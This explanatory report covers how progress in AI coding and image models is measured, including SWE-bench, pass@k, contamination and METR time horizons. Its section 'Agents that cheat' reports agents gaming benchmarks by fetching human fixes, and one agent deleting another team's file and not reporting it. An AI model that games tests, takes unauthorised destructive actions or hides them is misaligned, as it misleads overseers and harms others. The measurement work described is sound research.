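# Measuring and forecasting progress in AI code generation and image generation

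## What code and image models do, and what counts as progress

In AI code generation, machine-learning models write computer programs from instructions in ordinary language. In AI image generation, they make pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Both are widely used outside research. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image models alone. Forecasts of AI progress, and estimates of the harm AI could do, often start from how quickly these models have improved. Extrapolating that improvement requires measuring it first, and code and images have to be measured in rather different ways.

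### How a language model writes code

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It handles text as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word, part of a word or a symbol. From the tokens so far, the network computes how likely each possible next token is. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Source code is text too, so the same procedure writes programs. OpenAI made Codex by taking a general language model and training it further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). A user typed a function's name and a sentence or two on what the function should do, and Codex wrote the body. Because the choice of tokens was partly random, a second attempt at the same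 request could succeed after the first had failed.

One pass of this kind is enough for a short function. Most programming happens inside a repository, the full collection of files that make up a project, where the programmer has to find the right file, change it, run the project and repair whatever the change broke. An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a command line, until it finishes a task. It needs a scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools and runs its working loop. (Programmers also say "harness".)

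*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of OpenAI's current coding agent, which shares the name Codex with the 2021 model but is a different system. The scaffold first builds a prompt from the available tools, the folders the agent may write to and the user's request, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model then returns either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to run something. Here, it first requests a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the printed text to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message ("I added the diagram") instead of another tool call. One request can take hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one query, so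 in a long job the scaffold eventually replaces the accumulated record with a shorter one.

The model never accesses files directly. An agent's results depend on both the model and the scaffold, so a better scaffold can raise a score with no change to the model.

### How a model turns a prompt into a picture

The text-to-image systems that became famous in 2022 mostly used diffusion, a method that Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, sets out step by step. Training starts from a real picture $x_0$. The software picks a step $t$ at random and mixes in random noise $\varepsilon$, the equivalent of static on a television:

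$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as $t$ grows. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise, and training shrinks the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise, removes some of the noise the network predicts, and repeats until a clean picture remains. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture, which takes much less computation, and expand the result at the end.

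A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the network takes as a second input when it learns to predict the noise. When generating a picture, the software often computes the prediction twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference. Exaggerating it more makes the pictures sharper and closer to the prompt, but less varied. A developer can therefore trade one of these qualities for another by changing this setting, without improving the model, which is one reason not to score pictures with a single number.

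In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, then the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The company's previous image models, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, used diffusion. OpenAI (2025) describes the new generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it, as a language model produces a sentence. OpenAI trained the model on online images and text together. Because the same model now handles both the conversation and the picture, a user can ask for a change in plain words and keep the same character from one version to the next. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI also said the model could handle 10 to 20 distinct objects in a picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. This is a developer's claim at a product launch, but image models did have trouble with many objects at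 the time.

### From 2021 to late 2026

Code models have taken on larger jobs over time. In July 2021, Codex wrote single functions, and a version of it powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as a programmer types. In March 2024, the team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from public Python projects, announced SWE-agent, which let a language model work through a whole repository. OpenAI launched its command-line agent in April 2025. In January 2026, *OpenAI spills technical details about how its AI coding agent works* (Edwards, 2026) described coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, as having something of a "ChatGPT moment". In May 2026, the SWE-bench team released ProgramBench, whose tasks require building a meaningful piece of software from scratch. Three months later, OpenAI reported a significant advance in agentic coding in Astra, a model it had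 not yet released, and tightened security around it.

Image generation has changed more in how people use it. DALL-E 2 arrived in April 2022. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) explains that one network turned the caption into a numerical summary of a suitable picture, a diffusion model drew a small picture from the summary, and two more networks enlarged it to 1,024 pixels a side. The user typed a caption and accepted the result. Google's Imagen followed with a simpler design and a much larger text encoder. After the GPT-4o launch in 2025, Google released Nano Banana in August, Nano Banana Pro in November and Nano Banana 2 the following February (Raisinghani, *Nano Banana 2*, 2026). In April 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 added a mode that searches the web and plans the layout before it draws (eWeek, *OpenAI Debuts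 ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*, 2026). OpenAI scheduled DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 for retirement on 12 May 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, 2026). The September release, Images 2.5, concentrated on making edits that change only what the user asked to change.

Code generation and image generation have recently overlapped. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) had the coding model GPT-6 Astra make pictures by writing a web page whose code draws them, and compared them with pictures from dedicated image models.

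### Running a program, judging a picture

One of the problems that Chen and colleagues wrote to test Codex asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. To check a model's attempt, a computer runs it on the list 5, 8, 7, 1 and checks that the result is 12. A program that always returns 12 would pass this test but fail the next one, a list of five 3s, where the answer is 9. Programmers call such checks unit tests. A correct program can pass them however it is written, which matters because the same task has a vast number of correct solutions that look nothing alike. Unit tests also take little effort to run. Chen and colleagues generated 200 attempts at each of 164 problems, or 32,800 programs in all, which would have been too many for people to grade.

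An image can't be tested by running it, as code can. Ramesh and colleagues used an automatic measure of image quality for DALL-E 2, but warned that it did not always agree with human judgment. They therefore also showed people pairs of images and asked which looked more like a photograph and which fitted the caption better. Collecting such judgments costs money, and the answers vary from person to person.

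Still, some of what a prompt demands can be checked as fact, and Hu and colleagues built their test from such demands. One prompt calls for 23 dice whose faces sum to 131, and another for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. A short program can add up the dice once a second AI model has found them in the picture and drawn a box around each one. Hu and colleagues dropped tasks where the boxes kept going wrong, but even these factual checks can still be wrong because the second model makes mistakes. Prompts also leave some things open, such as style and beauty. In the same study, the coding models followed prompts more strictly than the dedicated image models but made less pleasing pictures. Which kind of model is better depends on whether the customer cares more about accuracy, as in a diagram, or looks, as in a poster.

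Some qualities of code also require judgment, such as whether a colleague could read the program next year, because tests do not measure them. Tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the instructions never mention, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Evaluating code still requires much less judgment than evaluating images. Much of the work on measuring code goes into writing better tests, while image evaluation involves more effort to find a judge to trust.

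### The vocabulary of progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote, with their unit tests, form the benchmark HumanEval. A frontier model is one whose performance is at or near the best available when it is released. Codex was a frontier model in 2021, but a model of the same ability released today would be far behind the frontier.

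One way a benchmark becomes less useful is saturation, when the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Hu and colleagues give the example of GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right colours and numbers. The best score was 0.61 out of 1 when GenEval appeared in 2023, and recent models score about 0.90. A high score on a saturated benchmark still shows that a model is competent.

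Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to letting students see exam questions beforehand. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who haven't seen the questions. In February 2026 the company reported that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of a task in SWE-bench Verified (500 bug reports that engineers had vetted), could reproduce details of the bug report and the human-written fix word for word. The concern is as old as code models, and Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because GitHub, where they got their training data, already contained solutions to many existing problems.

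The last term, capability threshold, comes from safety policy and means a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. Governments now have an interest in such commitments too, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document relating its safety practices to California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice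 for general-purpose AI.

### Three questions that people confuse

Arguments about AI easily shift between three questions: how good a model is, how fast models are improving, and what the improvement leads to. Evidence that settles one of these questions may be nearly useless for another.

The first concerns a single model at a single time, so a score can measure it if the tasks, scaffold and number of attempts are clear. Speed is harder to measure because it requires a series of comparable scores. In early 2026 OpenAI noted that the best result on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only six percentage points in six months, a slower pace than before. At least part of this slowdown came from the benchmark itself. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 of the problems that one of its models kept failing, and well over half had serious faults. Contamination has the opposite effect, since it can raise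 scores even when ability hasn't improved.

The apparent speed of progress also depends on whether one follows the best score or a single developer's models. On Hu and colleagues' test in October 2026, Nano Banana Pro, then almost a year old, still beat every newer dedicated image model they tried. The best score among dedicated image models had therefore not risen for most of a year, even though OpenAI's image models had improved on the same test with each release.

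The size of an improvement is a poor guide to its effects. Astra's progress in coding and cybersecurity bore directly on whether the model could attack computer systems by itself. OpenAI also called Images 2.5 a major step forward and tested it against the same framework. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) places the model below the High threshold for both cybersecurity and biology, and finds no evidence of meaningful risk that it could speed up AI's own development, since an image model cannot write and run code. The new danger OpenAI did identify is that more realistic pictures make more convincing fakes of real people and events.

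## Scoring code by running tests

A coding score is usually a pass rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks for which a model wrote code that passed every test. An evaluator chooses the tasks, fixes the scaffold and the budget, runs the model, runs the tests and reports the rate with its error. These choices can change a score by more than a new generation of models does.

### From a bug report to a pass rate

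Each task in SWE-bench starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that a project's programmers have already resolved, so a human-written fix and tests for it exist. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. OpenAI describes two sets of tests per task. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, which shows that the fix broke nothing else. The model has to pass all the tests to get credit.

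Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the scaffold and budget the research group uses to run the 500-task subset. Epoch AI gives every model a command line and file-editing tools, and stops a run after 2 million tokens of new input and output. It cuts off network access and tells the model not to alter the tests. It also drops 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, so its scores cover 484 tasks.

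A pass rate has a margin of error because a different selection of similar tasks would have given a slightly different result. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In February 2026 the SWE-bench team ran the current models on the Verified subset with the same scaffold and prompt. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 first at 76.8% and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 75.6%. Each score has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so the gap of 1.2 points, or six tasks, is too small to show which model is better.

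Since both models attempted the same tasks, we can compare them more precisely by using only the tasks where their results differ. If one model alone solves $b$ tasks and the other alone solves $c$, the standard error of the gap is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. If the split were 30 to 24, the standard error would be 1.5 points, still more than the gap of 1.2. Neither formula accounts for the narrow selection of tasks. Of the 500 tasks, 231 come from a single project, Django, a toolkit for building websites.

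### Several attempts at each task

Evaluators sometimes allow a model more than one try. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task passes its tests. The obvious estimate takes the share of attempts that passed, $c$ out of $n$, and computes $1-(1-c/n)^k$, but this comes out too low on average. For HumanEval, Chen and colleagues used an unbiased estimator instead. The evaluator makes $n$ attempts, at least as many as $k$, counts the $c$ that pass, and works out how often a random choice of $k$ of them would include a success:

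$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from all $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose $k$ from the failures alone. If 3 of 10 attempts pass and $k=5$, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts from all ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so pass@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or 0.917. The obvious estimate, $1 - (1 - 0.3)^5$, gives 0.832. For $k=1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, which is 0.3 here. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

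Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. More recently, AI-Radar tested Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, on 48 new tasks from GitHub and reported a success rate of 52.9% with one attempt and 70.8% with five (pass@5). The rate for multiple attempts is relevant to a user who has tests that can pick out a working one. Without such tests, the single-attempt rate is closer to what the user gets.

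### From single functions to whole programs

By about 2024, HumanEval no longer separated the best models, which were solving roughly nine in ten of its short functions on the first try. LiveCodeBench replaced hand-written exercises with problems from programming contests. Each problem has a publication date, so an evaluator can keep only those that appeared after a model's training data ends. The task is still to write one self-contained program, which needs no agent. In mid-2026, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reported a LiveCodeBench score of 89.8% for that Anthropic model, so this benchmark also has little room left to measure improvement.

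SWE-bench set much larger tasks, using 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects. Codesota's *SWE-bench* reports that Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of them without an agent scaffold at the benchmark's launch in October 2023, and that the SWE-agent scaffold raised the figure to 12.47% the following March. Some of the failures were due to flaws in the benchmark, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

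The best series of scores on the Verified subset uses mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately plain scaffold that gives the model only a command line. Scores with it rose from 65% in July 2025 to 76.8% in the February 2026 run. By 1 September 2026, *SWE-bench Verified* by Vals AI, an independent model-testing company, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4%. Vals AI then stopped running the benchmark on new releases because it had saturated. The tasks are also fairly small, and a human programmer would need less than an hour for 455 of the 500.

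SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, keeps the SWE-bench format but uses harder tasks. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, and Scale AI holds back further sets. Codesota reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored above 70% on Verified, first scored about 23% on Pro. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting 80.3% for Claude Fable 5 using its own scaffold, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

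All of these benchmarks give the model either a precise request or an existing project. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) instead gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, and the agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Its 200 tasks come from public projects, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Within a limit of 1,000 steps and six hours, the agent can run the original program any number of times, but it can't read the program's code or use the internet. It can choose any programming language and design, because the hidden tests compare only behaviour, such as what each program prints for the same input.

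An AI agent wrote those tests too, by exploring the original program and its source. Yang and colleagues threw out any test that the original failed or that a dummy program passed. The median task has 770 tests, and a program must pass all of them to resolve the task. None of the nine models resolved a task in the first evaluation, which used mini-SWE-agent. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. A week later, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported that GPT-5.5 had resolved 0.5% of tasks, or one program in 200, and nearly resolved 13.5%. Those runs predate the models that now lead SWE-bench Verified, so they are a poor guide to what agents can rebuild at the end of 2026.

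### Contamination and faulty tests

Contamination can show when a model solves a task whose instructions omit a required detail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which isn't in the issue. In its written reasoning, the model recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter was added around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Gemini 3 Flash and models from OpenAI and Anthropic for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced specific details of some fixes.

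Another way to check for contamination is to test models on recent tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.6% on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 but 51.7% on AI-Radar's 48 tasks, which come from SWE-rebench, a leaderboard that continually collects recent changes from GitHub. With only 48 tasks, the second score has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 24-point gap. But the new tasks may be harder, so the gap is more an upper limit on the effect of contamination than a measurement of it.

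Yang and colleagues tried to detect memorised code by forbidding models from using the original program's language, which should stop them from succeeding by reciting the source. The two strongest Claude models did worse under this rule, but all three GPT models did better, perhaps because it pushed them towards a language they were better at.

Faulty tests can raise or lower a score. OpenAI's audit of 138 hard Verified tasks found that 35.5% had tests so narrow that they rejected correct repairs. Another 18.8% had tests for things the task never requested. One of these tasks comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the issue described will fail.

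Tests that check too little let bad code through. In OpenAI's audit of one coding benchmark, human reviewers marked 9.4% of the tasks as having such tests, while a review process built around AI agents marked 4.1%. Code that passes can still be unacceptable for reasons no test covers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would reject many patches that pass.

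OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores on 23 February 2026, citing both contamination and faulty tests. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix. Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed" without giving a reason. It estimates that 5–10% of the tasks have errors, a rate it called relatively low in an earlier review. OpenAI's audit implies a higher rate, since it found errors in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark.

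Even by the lower estimate of faulty tasks, the last few points on this benchmark no longer measure the ability to fix bugs. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, fewer than the 25 to 50 that are faulty by Epoch AI's estimate. If OpenAI's count is right, the model passed at least 67 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. It may have passed some of them through skilled guesses about what the project's programmers would have done, and it probably passed others from memory.

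### What the scaffold contributes

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran several models on SWE-bench Pro with Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. It also ran OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own Codex. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* sets the results beside the scores that the developers reported:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
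| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6 points with the Terminus-2 scaffold, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4 in the developers' figures. The smallest model in the table gains almost 15 points from the change of scaffold, several times as much as the largest model.

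A model can score lower with its developer's own scaffold than with another one. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI got 82.6% from GPT-5.5 with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly for models that had not changed. Scores also depend on how much a model reasons before it answers. On SWE-rebench, the open model GPT-OSS-120B nearly doubled its score in high-effort mode.

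Evaluators using the same scaffold can still get different scores. With mini-SWE-agent, the SWE-bench team measured Claude Haiku 4.5 at 70.0% and Vals AI measured it at 66.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, their scores agreed to within half a point.

### Agents that cheat

An agent with a command line can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem itself. CAIS caught agents searching a repository's stored history for the later human fix, or fetching the repaired code from the internet. The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination. Like ordinary contamination, it inflates the score, but it happens during the test, so an evaluator can find it in the record of the agent's commands and can often prevent it. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses, but warned that stronger models may find ways around these restrictions.

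Yang and colleagues also tested four models on ProgramBench without such barriers, giving them internet access but telling them that cheating was not allowed. A panel of nine AI judges flagged three of the models on 20–36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code, and flagged the weakest, GPT-5 mini, on 1%. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of the stronger models' tasks, so these rates are rough, and Yang and colleagues chose to block the internet rather than rely on detection. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for judges by planting shortcuts in the tasks that software can detect an agent taking.

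Cheating rates vary widely between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two Google models released within a week of each other, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than tampering with a scorer. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

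Subtracting these rates from a model's benchmark score would be wrong, because opportunities to cheat differ between tests. Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

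### Deciding whether two scores are comparable

1. Check that both scores use the same version of the benchmark and the same tasks. If one evaluator left some out, work out the largest difference that could make. For Epoch AI's 16 missing tasks it is 3.2 points.
2. Check that both count the same thing. A pass@5 score does not belong beside a single-try score, nor "nearly resolved" beside "resolved".
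3. Compare the scaffold, the token limit and the reasoning setting. Where they differ, the scores compare two whole systems and can't isolate the models.
4. Find out whether the agents could reach the internet or the repository's later history, and whether anyone checked for cheating.
5. Compare the date the tasks became public with the date each model's training data ends.
6. Compute the standard error of the gap. Treat a gap of less than about two standard errors as a tie.

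The rise on SWE-bench Pro from about 23% for GPT-5 to 80.3% for Claude Fable 5 fails at the third step because the two scores come from different scaffolds. CAIS found that changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on this benchmark by as much as 25 points. If GPT-5 gained all 25 points, it would score about 48%, and the rise would shrink from about 57 points to 32. A difference that large on 731 tasks is still far more than chance could produce, so the improvement is real, but a trend line through the two published scores could be nearly twice as steep as it should be.

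## Measuring the length of software task a model can complete

Pass rates on different benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified and ProgramBench, can't be plotted as one measure of progress, and each series ends when its benchmark saturates. In March 2025 METR proposed a common scale that measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, from looking up a fact to a day of engineering. A model's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* argues for using length because agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step.

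### From timed experts to a horizon

Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program scores the result. Some take a person seconds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives an example near the long end, speeding up a Python program by moving its work to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

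METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task usually gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When too few people succeed, METR usually uses an expert's estimate instead.

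According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a scaffold for a new model using a small, separate set of tasks, then launch six independent runs of every task in the main set. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

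METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to the successes and failures:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human $t$ minutes, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits $h$ and $b$ to make the observed results as likely as possible. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, which means a family of nine counts as three tasks.

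Suppose that $h$ is 120 minutes and $b$ is 0.6. On a two-hour task the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Every doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-0.6}$, or 0.55. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the odds fall from 1 to about 0.30, which is a 23% chance. To find the 80% horizon, we look for the length at which the odds are 4 to 1:

$$t_{80}=h\cdot 2^{-\ln(4)/b}=120\cdot 2^{-2.31}\approx 24\text{ minutes}$$

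METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for any success rate. In the example, the 99% horizon is 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

These are realistic numbers. On the forum LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. They imply a slope of about 0.57. Users should therefore expect an 80% success rate only on tasks less than a fifth as long as the 50% figure.

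A 50% horizon could mean that a model consistently solves half of the tasks of that length, or that it solves each one half of the time. METR's data fall between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a model's repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The expected figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and the fitted curve were right. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of six tasks.

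Researchers use the logistic curve for convenience, and nobody has derived it from how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared it, on a collection of mathematical programming problems, with a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of the task. The two curves ranked the models in much the same way and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. They differ more away from the 50% point. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours, exponential decay predicts a 6% chance of success on an eight-hour task and an 80% horizon of 39 minutes, while the logistic curve predicts 23% and 24 minutes.

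### The series so far

METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months in the March 2025 study. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most recent leader in the series, or nearly eleven doublings in six years. The models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that take them more than about four hours.

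By the end of that year, most of the suite had become too easy for the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows how the estimates changed for six of them, giving 50% horizons in minutes with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

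| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% although the model hadn't changed. METR had also changed the software it used to run the tests, but three models it ran on the new tasks had nearly the same horizons with both systems. Most of the change came from the tasks and from chance. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

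Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the recent trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days, a figure that uses the old estimates for models METR could no longer easily test. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the versions share 155 tasks. They are therefore not independent replications, and their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

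In February 2026 METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* gives the first estimate as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting: a penalty term in the regression had kept it from finding the most likely values of $h$ and $b$. Two days later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR. The figures in the table date from before the correction.)

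METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already said that much longer tasks were needed, because most of the tasks used in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added the longer tasks on 20 November 2026 in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the frontier horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

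Much of the difference between the original doubling time of seven months and the new figure of 3.6 months comes from the choice of years, so it doesn't show that progress has doubled in speed since March 2025. Version 1.1 already gave 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, and the new figure falls between them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the rate in the original plot, which is close to Version 1.1's 4.3 months. The data support a faster pace after 2023 than before, but they don't show that the pace picked up again during 2026.

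### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

METR computes its intervals by resampling. It draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It fits the curve to each sample, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval.

This works well when a model fails on plenty of tasks, but Opus 4.6 failed on too few. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that should take a person over eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If a draw leaves out the few it never solved, the fitted curve hardly drops over the range of the data and can cross 50% far beyond the longest task. The interval therefore extends much further above the estimate than below it. It runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at 131 days per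 doubling.

As with pass rates, these intervals overstate the uncertainty when comparing models that attempted the same tasks, because an unusually easy set raises all their horizons together.

The human times are a separate weakness, because some are estimates and the resampling treats all of them as exact. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks without a valid measured time at 29%. The share is far higher among long tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the other 26.

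In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, which widened the intervals by 14%. If all the human times were off by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's average also omits people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

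If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, so the line on METR's chart shifts up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error that the public data can't rule out. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are.

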